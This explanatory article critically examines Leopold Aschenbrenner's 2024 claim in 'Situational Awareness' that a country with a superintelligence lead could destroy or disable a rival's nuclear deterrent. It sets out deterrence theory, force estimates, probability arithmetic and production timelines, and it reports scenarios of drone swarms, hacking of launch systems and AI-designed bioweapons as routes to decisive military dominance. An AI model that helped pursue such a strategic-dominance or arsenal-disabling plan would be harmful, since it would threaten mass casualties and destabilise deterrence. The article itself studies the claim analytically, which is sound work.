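# The Claim in "Situational Awareness" (2024) That Superintelligence Could Disable Rival Nuclear Forces

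## The essays, their author and how nuclear deterrence works

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published it online in June 2024. In its 165 pages, he argues that AI systems will soon do the work of human researchers and then far surpass all humans, and that the United States must build such systems before China does. In one passage, he writes that a country with a sufficient lead could probably destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Nuclear-armed states spend heavily to protect their forces from such an attack.

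### The series and its author

The series has five parts. Part I extends past trends in computing power and algorithms towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work of a skilled human. Aschenbrenner uses a narrower test, whether AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, because Part II supposes that such systems would go to work on AI itself. Hundreds of millions of them could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. This rapid progress, driven by AI systems doing AI research, is the intelligence explosion. It would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans across all cognitive fields.

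The four essays in Part III cover the challenges of building the data centres and power supply, keeping AI secrets from foreign spies, controlling systems much smarter than people, and competing with China. The nuclear claim takes up a few paragraphs of the China essay, "The Free World Must Prevail". In Part IV Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will end up with its own AGI project, and Part V is a short epilogue on what follows if he is right.

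In the China essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Writers on superintelligence also use a broader term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to such a lead. A country hopelessly behind in every other respect can still refuse a demand if it can answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Much of the argument that second place in AI means subjection therefore depends on the short nuclear passage.

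Aschenbrenner came to the subject from philanthropy and AI. He worked for the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, and then spent about a year at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). At OpenAI he was on the Superalignment team, which was meant to develop techniques to control a future super-AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. In a podcast interview summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he denied that a document he had shared contained sensitive information. He also said the company had earlier given him a formal warning after he raised concerns about its security with the board.

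By the time the essays drew wide attention, Aschenbrenner had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios (2024) reported that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the firm's hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion by March 2026, though the magazine ran a headline in July saying that the fund "nearly blew up". He therefore had a financial interest in fast AI progress, which is a reason to read his forecasts with some care but has little bearing on whether submarines can be found.

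Aschenbrenner writes in a note at the front of the series that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, "general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip" (SF being San Francisco). The people he thanks by name for formative discussions include AI researchers, a philanthropist and a podcaster. Axios found the series speculative but useful as a synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to each other. Aschenbrenner had inside knowledge of AI laboratories, so readers have some reason to trust his account of what people there expected. He had no comparable knowledge of sonar, missile bases or launch procedures. An outsider can be right about such things, but the nuclear claim has to be judged on its arguments because his career doesn't make it more credible.

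### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so damaging that the attack would not be worth making. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. If two countries each had a hundred missiles in places known to the other, and either could destroy all the other's missiles in a surprise attack, neither arsenal would deter anything. Both governments would also know that whoever fired first would win, so each would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. If enough missiles on each side were sure to survive, neither would gain anything by firing first.

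Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda write that the wish to keep this capability secure is perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states keep modernising their weapons. They track the world's arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington.

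A counterforce strike attacks an enemy's weapons and their command system rather than its cities. It can partly succeed by reducing the damage the enemy can do in return. A disarming first strike, which strategists also call a splendid first strike, is a counterforce strike that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Aschenbrenner's claim is about a disarming strike, which is much harder to achieve than partial success.

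Russia has 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, about two would survive on average. The chance of destroying all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 198, or about 14 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance against each one. Most of these launchers carry a missile with an estimated three warheads, so two surviving launchers could mean six nuclear explosions.

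The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', and the error could go in either direction. A shared fault, for example in the launchers' communications, could disable many of them at once. A mistake in the attacker's intelligence could also leave a whole regiment untouched.

Six explosions would be a small fraction of what Russia could do today, yet few governments would accept them in exchange for victory. A 100-kiloton warhead, a common size on modern submarine missiles, has more than six times the power of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. British policy shows how small a force a government may consider sufficient. The United Kingdom has four submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles, and it commits itself to keeping at least one hidden at sea at all times. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the submarine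 on patrol carries about 40 warheads. On the British view, the deterrent would still work if everything else were lost in port. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues write in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that no nuclear-armed state apart from the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons.

How many warheads are "enough" to deter an attacker is a judgement about how much loss the attacker would tolerate. A government that believed war was coming anyway might tolerate more than one that felt secure. Missile defence also matters, because a system that could not stop a full arsenal might cope with what remained after a counterforce strike. This helps to explain why Russia's leaders have long held that US missile defence is a future threat to their ability to retaliate.

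### Land missiles, submarines and bombers

The large nuclear powers spread their weapons across three kinds of delivery system, so that an attacker would have to defeat all three at once.

Land-based intercontinental missiles stand in silos or travel on vehicles. A silo, which is a hardened underground shaft, is easy to command and quick to fire, but it never moves, and satellites can photograph it. An accurate nuclear warhead can destroy it. Missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads make the exchange worse for the defender, because one attacking missile can threaten as many as ten silos, according to Kristensen and Korda. A mobile launcher, which is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China have many of them, and the United States has none for intercontinental missiles.

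Submarines at sea are the forces most likely to survive a surprise attack, because the attacker does not know where they are. But not all submarines are at sea. Of the 14 American boats, two are usually in long-term maintenance without missiles, and one or two of the remaining 12 may also be out of action. A boat in port is a stationary target, so an attacker has a reason to strike when more boats are in port. Submarines carry about 970 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American missiles.

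Bombers are slower than missiles, but unlike missiles they can be recalled, so crews can take off on warning and turn back if the alarm is false. In peacetime, the bombers' nuclear weapons normally stay in storage, and the aircraft sit at known airfields that are vulnerable to attack. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers in June 2025. The United States has 65 bombers for nuclear missions, Russia about 60 and China about 20.

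### Warning and command

Vulnerable missiles can still deter if a country can launch them after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. This is called launch on warning. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. In that time satellites have to detect the launch, radars have to confirm it and a leader has to decide whether to fire. Russia and the United States both require two independent methods of detection before they treat an attack as real.

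China appears to be building something similar. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Department of Defense assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. China says its policy of never using nuclear weapons first is unchanged.

Launching on warning is dangerous for the country that relies on it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in an article on Nuclear Watch New Mexico's website, argues that vulnerable silos would push a president towards a "use-or-lose logic", and the warning might be false. An attacker therefore needs more than the ability to destroy missiles. It must also strike before the other side can notice and respond, or in a way that the warning sensors do not detect.

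Deterrence also depends on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to order and carry out a nuclear launch. A country with a thousand intact missiles has no deterrent if nobody can give a valid order to fire them. Strategists call an attack on a country's leaders and their communications decapitation, and states prepare for it with duplicate channels. At Yurya, for example, Russia has three missile launchers that carry no warheads and serve as back-up transmitters of launch codes. Such arrangements are among the most secret that any government has, and outsiders can say far less about how well they would work than about the number of missiles.

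### The forces of the United States, Russia and China

The table gives estimates for early 2026. The warhead and submarine figures come from Kristensen and Korda. The numbers of Russian and Chinese missiles in silos and on vehicles are totals of the individual types listed in the Bulletin's table for Russia and the one for China in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| | United States | Russia | China |
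|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 198 | 132 |

These numbers are less certain than they look. SIPRI and the Bulletin rely on the same small team, so their agreement is not an independent check. The United States and Russia used to declare their deployed forces under the New START treaty, but it expired in February 2026. The American figure of 400 counts missiles and excludes several dozen empty silos. The exact number of loaded Russian silos is uncertain because at least one regiment seems to have given up its old missiles while it waits for new ones.

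China is the hardest case. Most of its silos are new, and the Pentagon believes only about 100 of those in the new fields hold missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The table also leaves out 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range mobile missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Perhaps a third of them have a nuclear role. An attacker might not be able to tell which ones and, if so, would have to hunt all 300.

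Nearly all Chinese warheads seem to be stored away from their launchers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, add that President Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Separate storage protects against accidents and disobedience, but it also means that a surprise attack in peacetime could target the storage sites and the roads leading out of them, and might not need to find every launcher. In a crisis, the warheads would already be distributed, and an attacker would have to hit many more targets spread over a wider area.

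## What the essays and the interview say about rival nuclear forces

Aschenbrenner discusses rival nuclear arsenals in three paragraphs of the China essay in Situational Awareness. One lists ways to disable them, and the other two describe the result and how soon it might come. He also touches on the subject in two other essays and returns to it several times in a long podcast interview. The strength of his wording, the means of disabling the arsenals, and the size of the lead vary between versions. He writes on his website that each essay should stand on its own, which may be why he restates the claim each time and never compares the versions.

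### The passage in the China essay

Aschenbrenner states flatly in the heading above the three paragraphs that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He begins the text below it more cautiously, writing that it "seems likely" the advantage would be enough to "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He gives no probability, but "seems likely" ordinarily means better than even, so showing that such an attack might succeed or might fail doesn't settle whether he is right.

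Aschenbrenner describes what the leading country could do, but he doesn't recommend a strike. Later in the essay he proposes that the United States, once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and a regime of non-proliferation and safety rules would follow.

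A country can lose its deterrent and still have a few weapons, so "take out" could mean several things. Aschenbrenner narrows the meaning in the next paragraph, where he writes that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". One or two warheads on cities would cause significant casualties, so he is claiming either a disarming first strike or a partial strike followed by a defence that stops nearly all the remaining weapons.

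Aschenbrenner begins with submarines. He says better sensor networks and analysis "could locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines". This leaves open whether they could find quieter submarines that a rival might build later. It also covers only locating the submarines, and an attacker would still have to track each one until the strike and sink it. Aschenbrenner doesn't say what the sensors would detect, such as sound or a wake.

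Aschenbrenner mentions mobile launchers only in brackets ("similarly for mobile missile launchers"). He treats finding them as the same problem as finding submarines, although submarines hide in deep water and launchers hide on roads, in forests and in tunnels. He doesn't mention silos or bomber bases. Their positions are already known, but missiles in silos can still be launched on warning, and better sensors wouldn't prevent that.

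Drones have the largest role in the passage. "Millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones", helped by advances in stealth, "could infiltrate behind enemy lines", then find the nuclear forces, sabotage them and attack the people and systems that command them. Of the means he lists, this one comes closest to covering the whole task, and it is the only one that bears on launch on warning. He writes that the drones would work "surreptitiously", and a rival that didn't notice them would have no reason to fire. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the advances in stealth, which he mentions in passing.

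Aschenbrenner describes two ways missile defence could improve. First, better sensors and targeting "could dramatically improve" it, and he compares this with the interception of about 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel. Then, "if there is an industrial explosion", robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. An industrial explosion is his term for very fast growth in physical output once robots build factories and more robots. China has about 475 silos and mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If each held one missile, two thousand interceptors per missile would come to 950,000, which fits his mention of "millions of missile interceptors" earlier in the essay. Unlike the other means, which would destroy the rival's weapons before use, missile defence would only blunt the retaliation.

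The last item is "remotely deactivating all the nukes". Aschenbrenner puts it in brackets, as an example of the "completely new scientific and technological paradigms" that he says he has left out of the argument so far. He doesn't explain how it would work, and the rest of the paragraph doesn't depend on this example.

The essay's paragraph on nuclear forces has no footnotes and cites no sources. Nine of the essay's fourteen footnotes are about Chinese AI models, chips and stolen algorithms.

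### From "could" to "no contest"

"Situational Awareness" uses "could" for each of these means. The next paragraph opens with "It would simply be no contest" and ends with the claim that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". The essay gives no reason there for the change from "could" to "would".

Just before the nuclear passage, Aschenbrenner concedes that "we don't know the limits of science" and that many frictions could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive military advantage doesn't require godlike advances. That is reasonable for tanks and aircraft, where an army with a large edge can win despite some losses. Nuclear forces are a harder case because the attacker has to disable nearly all of them.

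The chance of disarming a rival by at least one of several possible methods depends on how the methods combine. If three independent methods could each disarm the rival alone, and each had an even chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. In that case, "seems likely" would be a modest claim.

But most of the methods on the list are parts of one plan. The sensors have to find the submarines and the launchers, and the strike has to land before the rival fires on warning. If each of these three steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, and independence is a poor assumption here too. A superintelligence that could find submarines would probably be good at finding launchers, so the steps would tend to succeed or fail together.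 That raises the chance that every step works, but it makes alternative methods less useful as backups, because whatever defeated one might defeat the rest.

Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether the drones could disable a rival's nuclear forces, with missile defence stopping any missiles they missed, or whether the attacker would need a long series of methods, none sufficient alone. His argument is stronger in the first case.

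### Shorter statements in two other essays

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay on the intelligence explosion, the military claim is one item in a list of what superintelligence could do. Aschenbrenner writes that it would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and that "even early cognitive superintelligence might be enough", meaning AI that is superhuman at thinking but doesn't yet have robots to act through. He adds, "Perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme can deactivate adversary militaries." He doesn't name nuclear forces. The sentence could cover them, since they are part of a military, but he doesn't argue here that hackers could reach missile submarines.

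The same item also mentions missile defence, but with lasers in place of interceptors. Aschenbrenner tells readers to expect "invulnerable laser-based missile defense". In the China essay he uses "impenetrable" when he discusses in general the defences that upset deterrence, and the milder "dramatically improve" when he makes the nuclear argument. The difference matters to a country deciding whether to strike, because a dramatically improved defence might still let some warheads through.

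The same essay contains qualifications that are rarely repeated alongside the nuclear claim. Aschenbrenner writes that the error bars on his picture of superhuman ability across science and technology are "extremely large". He also allows that robots "might cause a few years of delay", because engineers would have to solve the remaining software problems, test machines in the physical world and build the first ones without robot labour. He writes that superintelligence could hack "any undefended" military, election or television system, but states defend their nuclear command systems about as heavily as anything they own.

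In *IV. The Project*, which predicts a government AGI programme, Aschenbrenner worries that "new classes of stealthy drone swarms" could carry out a pre-emptive strike on America's own nuclear deterrent. He lists them alongside other dangers, including superhuman hacking and engineered diseases, and says the initial priority should be defensive uses of superintelligence and countermeasures against those dangers. He also predicts that the entire US arsenal "will probably be obsolete" by the early 2030s, without separating nuclear weapons from conventional ones.

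This warning is consistent with the China essay, since whoever leads would have the drones. But if countermeasures to the swarms are worth building, the claim that superintelligence defeats nuclear forces holds only against a rival that lacks them. A rival far behind would lack them, but one six months behind, with its own superintelligence working on the problem, might have them.

### What he added in the interview

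Aschenbrenner gave a blunter account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that a lead of a couple of years could bring a decisive advantage that "even preempts nukes". Speaking in the present tense, he described sensors and software finding the submarines, and "millions or billions of mosquito-sized drones" taking out the submarines, the mobile launchers and "the other nukes".

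The interview differs from the essay in several ways. The drones are the size of mosquitoes instead of mice, which makes them several thousand times lighter and leaves much less room for a battery or an explosive. They also destroy submarines, whereas in the essay they slip behind enemy lines and sensors detect the submarines. Mosquito-sized drones do appear in the China essay, but there they carry poison and kill people. Taken literally, his remark that "right now" there are sensors and software to detect submarines would also mean that existing equipment can already do it, which he doesn't claim in writing.

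A four-hour interview can't fairly be held to the standard of a written text, but the size and targets of the drones changed without comment, which suggests that Aschenbrenner was using them to illustrate what advanced technology might do and had no particular weapon in mind.

About an hour later, Aschenbrenner was more careful, telling Patel, "I have some uncertainty on how easy that decisive advantage will be." He was "pretty confident" that if the leader had superintelligence, two years and the robots, it could get the equivalent of a 30-year lead in military technology, and the drones could "just take it out".

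He then said that an advantage might come sooner. He recalled the few hundred Spaniards who toppled the Aztec empire with some technological advantage, disease and cunning. An early superintelligence might similarly trick opposing generals into thinking it was their ally and design new biological weapons. He added that there was "maybe" even a fairly easy way to find "a paradigm that deactivates enemy nukes". The essays give no more detail on how this would work.

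Later, when discussing how fast the economy would change, he said that much of the time he was trying to tell the "modal story" because it was important to be concrete, and that he had a lot of uncertainty about how the 2030s would play out. A modal story is the most likely one, but when there are many possible futures, its probability can still be well under half. Near the end he called the whole picture his current best guess. Readers who quote "no contest" usually leave out these caveats, which he also left out of the nuclear passage.

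### Two versions of the claim

The statements contain two claims that need different evidence. In the strong-lead version, a country about two years ahead turns superintelligence into physical weapons and then dominates. In the early version, a country only months ahead wins with what its AI systems can do from inside a data centre, perhaps with a few drones and a laboratory.

| | Strong-lead version | Early version |
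|---|---|---|
| Lead over the rival | About two years | Months |
| What the leader has | Superintelligence, robots and the factories they build | The initial superintelligences, before wide deployment |
| Means | Sensors, huge drone swarms, missile defence | Hacking, smaller drone swarms aimed at leaders, biological weapons, perhaps a way to deactivate warheads |
| His wording | "would mean complete dominance", "pretty confident" | "plausible", "perhaps", "might be enough" |

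The two-year figure is approximate. In the China essay, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" could give the sort of edge the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

The early version is also less clearly about nuclear weapons. In the China essay, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast, and gives three examples. Hacking could shut down the rival's military. Small drone swarms could threaten "instant death" to every opposing leader and official, and to their families. New biological weapons could target particular ethnic groups. Of these, only the hacking would stop a missile launch. The other two are ways of frightening a government into giving in, and a government that still had its nuclear-armed submarines could threaten nuclear retaliation. The essay doesn't explicitly extend the early version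 to nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner did in the interview, both in the "maybe" about deactivation and in an earlier remark that a "super hacking ability" might let a country "completely deactivate the enemy arsenal".

An objection to one version of the claim may not apply to the other. If robot factories take ten years to build, the strong-lead version would be very hard to defend, but the early version would be unaffected. If no hacker can reach a launch system because nothing connects it to an outside network, the early version would lose most of its support. That would do little harm to the strong-lead version, whose drones could in principle damage the missile itself. Superhuman hacking, even if it is near, therefore supports only the early version, which Aschenbrenner was less sure of.

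Aschenbrenner isn't quite consistent about short leads. Explaining to Patel why a treaty to slow down AI would break, he said that "if we can get three months ahead, we win". About twelve minutes earlier he had described a three-month lead as "incredibly dangerous", with new weapons appearing and mutually assured destruction shifting "every few weeks". He writes in the essay that a country that barely inches ahead would probably get a pyrrhic victory. These remarks are consistent if "we win" describes the thinking that would tempt governments to break the treaty, but not if it predicts what a three-month lead would bring.

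### Where he still relies on deterrence

In the interview, Aschenbrenner relied on nuclear forces to protect superintelligence, which is odd if superintelligence makes those forces useless. Patel had pointed out that countries keep nuclear weapons in submarines, planes, bunkers and mountains, while a huge data centre sits in one place and a cruise missile could destroy it. Aschenbrenner agreed that the leader is very vulnerable when it has superintelligence on its computers but no robots or robot factories yet. A rival that sees the lead about to become permanent has an enormous incentive to hit the data centre first.

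In the interview, Aschenbrenner said the United States would be protecting its data centres "with the threat of nuclear retaliation". He compared this with Berlin around 1960, when Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy threatened full nuclear war if the Soviet Union moved on the western half of the city. He called relying on such a threat a terrible option, but the only one. He also conceded that a rival might attack without revealing itself. This is a serious weakness, because a government can't credibly threaten to retaliate against an unknown attacker.

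Aschenbrenner's comparison with Berlin must assume that China's deterrent still works when the United States makes the threat. The American threat over Berlin was so dangerous because the Soviet Union could have struck back. If the United States could already disarm China without significant casualties, guarding a data centre would be much less of a gamble.

In a footnote about the same period, Aschenbrenner writes that rivals will have a "limited window" and a big incentive to disable enemy superintelligence clusters (the data centres that run the AI) before the leader gains "a sufficient physical advantage". His examples of that advantage are impenetrable missile defence and drone swarms. The reliance on deterrence is therefore consistent with the nuclear claim, because it applies to the period before the leader has built the machines that defeat nuclear forces.

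This reading makes the strong-lead version more defensible but weakens the early one. If hacking alone could deactivate an arsenal, a rival would gain little from attacking between the arrival of superintelligence and that of drone swarms, because its weapons might already be disabled. The footnote makes sense only if there is a period when superintelligence exists and the rival's weapons still pose a threat. Aschenbrenner could reply that he doesn't know whether hacking will be enough, and that a government in this position should prepare for both cases. That is a fair reply, and it means the early version is a possibility to guard against but not one to base a plan on.

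In another footnote, Aschenbrenner explains why arms control worked in the 1980s. The superpowers cut their arsenals a great deal but kept thousands of weapons each, so mutually assured destruction held even if one side cheated. In the interview, he said that after a cut from 60,000 weapons to 10,000, a side that secretly built back up to 20,000 would gain almost nothing, and so would a small state that built its first bomb. But if the cut went to zero, whoever built one bomb would upset the balance. He thinks AI is like the zero case because a small secret lead could decide the outcome.

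This fits the nuclear claim, since he says in the same footnote that arms control becomes unstable when technology is changing fast. But he explains the old stability by the number of weapons and leaves out their ability to survive an attack, which he claims superintelligence could take away. Ten thousand weapons deter because an attacker can't destroy them all at once. If sensors could find every weapon and drones could reach it, a large arsenal would give its owner little more than some margin for the attacker's mistakes.

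The proposed deal with China is harder to place in the two phases. Aschenbrenner wants to offer it when it becomes clear that the United States "will decisively win". Rivals would then know, he writes, that "their only option is to come to the table". But the drones and missile defences would not yet be ready, so China would still have working nuclear weapons. It could use them to bargain for better terms, or to threaten war unless the Americans stopped building. He mentions only that rivals might make "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western projects, which he hopes an early offer would prevent.

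He also told Patel that the early uses of superintelligence should be to stabilise a volatile international situation, and that the United States would somehow need to "maintain mutually assured destruction with North Korea, Russia, and China". This is a coherent goal for a tense transition, but it is hard to reconcile with complete dominance. A country that could destroy its rivals' arsenals with little loss to itself would have to keep choosing to leave itself open to destruction, and its rivals would have to believe that it would keep doing so.

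## How a two-year lead is supposed to become a usable force

The weapons in the strong-lead version of Aschenbrenner's claim don't exist yet, so a country that reaches superintelligence two years before its rival has to invent the sensors and drones, build them, and get them close to the rival's forces while it is still ahead. Aschenbrenner gives fairly exact dates for the AI and much looser ones for the weapons.

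### The dates

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and that superintelligence might follow in 2028. In his slower scenario, parts of the research still need people for a year or two. AI would speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, and at least threefold a year later. By 2028 or 2029 progress would be at least ten times its old pace, leading to superintelligence by the end of the decade.

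The military dates come mostly from "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects a US government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the American arsenal will be obsolete by the early 2030s and will need "a wholesale replacement".

On those dates, a country that reached superintelligence in 2028 would have perhaps three to five years to replace its forces. A rival two years behind would reach it in 2030, partway through the replacement, and could start work on countermeasures.

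### What two years are worth

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, more than ten times the normal speed. Suppose the leader moves at ten times normal speed for two years while its rival continues at normal speed. The leader makes 20 years of progress and the rival makes two, so the gap is 18 years. Once the rival speeds up by the same factor, the gap stays at 18 years. In general, a lead of L years at s times normal speed is worth (s − 1) × L years of progress at normal speed.

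| Lead over the rival | 3 times normal speed | 10 times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 18 years | 28 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 27 years | 42 years |

Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. A two-year lead would produce a gap that large if the leader progressed at somewhat more than ten times the normal pace, which is consistent with his assumptions. The result is very sensitive to that speed, however. At three times the normal pace, the leader would end up only four years ahead of a rival progressing at the normal pace.

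*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the organisation Forethought, also argues that a century of technological progress could happen in under ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has. The paper expects mathematics and computer science to speed up most, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would lag. Software that picks a submarine's sound out of ocean noise belongs mostly with the fast fields, but a drone that has to fly, hide and carry out sabotage needs physical trials.

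The table also measures knowledge, not the equipment that armies fight with. The coalition's lead in 1991 consisted of tanks, aircraft and guided bombs that the United States and its allies had been buying, and training with, for a decade or more. A country whose designs are 20 years ahead of its rival's has a much less useful lead until it builds them.

### Iraq in 1991

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show that a lead can be decisive without being godlike. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. About half of the coalition's deaths came from accidents and other causes outside combat, so the comparison, if anything, understates the coalition's advantage in battle.

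The military analyst Stephen Biddle has argued that better weapons produced such a lopsided result in the 1991 Gulf War only because Iraqi units made mistakes that the coalition's better-trained crews could exploit. This objection may matter less for a future force of AI-controlled machines, since superintelligence would presumably supply the skill as well as the equipment.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that the 100-hour ground attack came at the end of a campaign of nearly seven months. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the coalition spent more than five months moving troops and supplies into the region, in full view, and then more than five weeks bombing Iraq. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little about the build-up. A nuclear-armed Iraq could have threatened the few Saudi ports and airfields where the troops were arriving.

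The coalition's victory in 1991 was also incomplete. Several hundred Iraqi tanks escaped, Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers went far worse than the tank battles. The coalition still achieved its aim of freeing Kuwait, but an attacker that left a nuclear-armed rival with the same proportion of its missiles would face retaliation on its cities. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that a 20-year lead wins a conventional war with few losses, and weak evidence about a disarming first strike.

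### From a design to a weapon in place

A disarming force has to be invented, tested, mass-produced and placed within reach of its targets. AI working inside a data centre directly speeds up invention. Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years, two for the design and eight for everything else. If AI produced the design overnight, the weapon would still take eight years. To finish in one year, the leader would also have to cut those eight years to one.

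Aschenbrenner answers this argument when he discusses AI research. He accepts the economists' point that if machines take over 70 per cent of a job, the remaining 30 per cent soon becomes the bottleneck, but replies that an AI researcher's work is entirely virtual, so AI could take over all of it without robots. This is a good reply for AI research, but it doesn't apply to drones, which have to be physically built.

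Testing is hard because the attack has to work almost perfectly the first time. The attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each of Russia's mobile launchers. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon is that reliable, engineers would need about 6,000 successful trials in a row, because a weapon that failed on average once in 2,000 attempts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 6,000 without a failure.

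Sending several drones to each launcher makes this much easier. Three drones that each had a 92 per cent chance of success would together give the same 99.95 per cent, and about 36 successful tests in a row would be enough to show that one drone was 92 per cent reliable. But this works only if the drones fail independently, and a Russian jammer or an unexpected type of shelter that defeated one drone would probably defeat all three. The attacker can't rule that out by testing, because it can't practise on the real Russian launchers. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligences to do as much of their research as possible in simulation, but a simulation would leave out any jammer or shelter that the attacker's intelligence had missed.

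Mass production looks less difficult, at least for the drones. A billion mouse-sized drones, at about 20 grams each, would weigh around 20,000 tonnes, about a fifth as much as a large aircraft carrier. The world's factories already make roughly a billion smartphones a year, so a billion drones is not an absurd number even without an industrial explosion. However, most of those phones are made in China, the rival Aschenbrenner has in mind.

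The leader then has to get the drones to their targets without anyone noticing. Aschenbrenner gives no estimate of how long that would take. A machine the size of a mouse can't carry enough energy to cross a continent, so something bigger has to take it most of the way. Working quickly makes secrecy harder, since a billion drones are easier to notice than a thousand, both in the factory and on the move.

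Recent American weapons programmes are far slower than Aschenbrenner would need. In 2020 the US Air Force signed the main development contract for Sentinel, its new intercontinental missile, and planned to field the first ones in 2029. By 2024 the Pentagon expected a delay of several years. The US Navy began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine at about the same time, in 2020, after more than a decade of planning, and said in 2024 that it would be 12 to 16 months late.

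Aschenbrenner could fairly object that these are peacetime programmes with human engineers and little urgency. The United States has gone much faster. The Navy got approval for the Polaris submarine missile at the end of 1956 and sent the first armed boat on patrol in November 1960, partly by cutting an unfinished attack submarine in two and adding a missile section. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce an atomic bomb, and roughly nine-tenths of its money went on building factories and making the nuclear material. So a determined government can field a new kind of nuclear force in three or four years without AI. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, the same pace would produce new weapons in 2031 or 2032, which fits his early 2030s timeline but not a two-year lead.

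A rival two years behind in AI would probably be about two years behind in factories too, so the leader could still get its weapons first. But by then the rival would have had its own superintelligence for a year or two. Aschenbrenner's version in his interview with Patel avoids this difficulty by assuming that the slow part is over and the leader already has superintelligence, the robots and a two-year lead.

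### Robots and factories that build themselves

Aschenbrenner's answer to the problem of physical delay is robotics. He writes that he once shared the worry that robots would hold everything up, but he now thinks that the hardware is nearly good enough and that the remaining problem is software, which hundreds of millions of automated researchers should be able to solve. He expects robotics to cause a few years of delay at most. Factories would first use human workers directed by AI, and later only robots.

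Aschenbrenner expects an industrial explosion to follow. Today, a company that keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce gets less from each additional one. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots and factories, that limit would go away, and he pictures factories spreading across the Nevada desert. He expects social resistance and regulation to slow this growth, but he thinks military competition might force governments to clear the way for weapons production.

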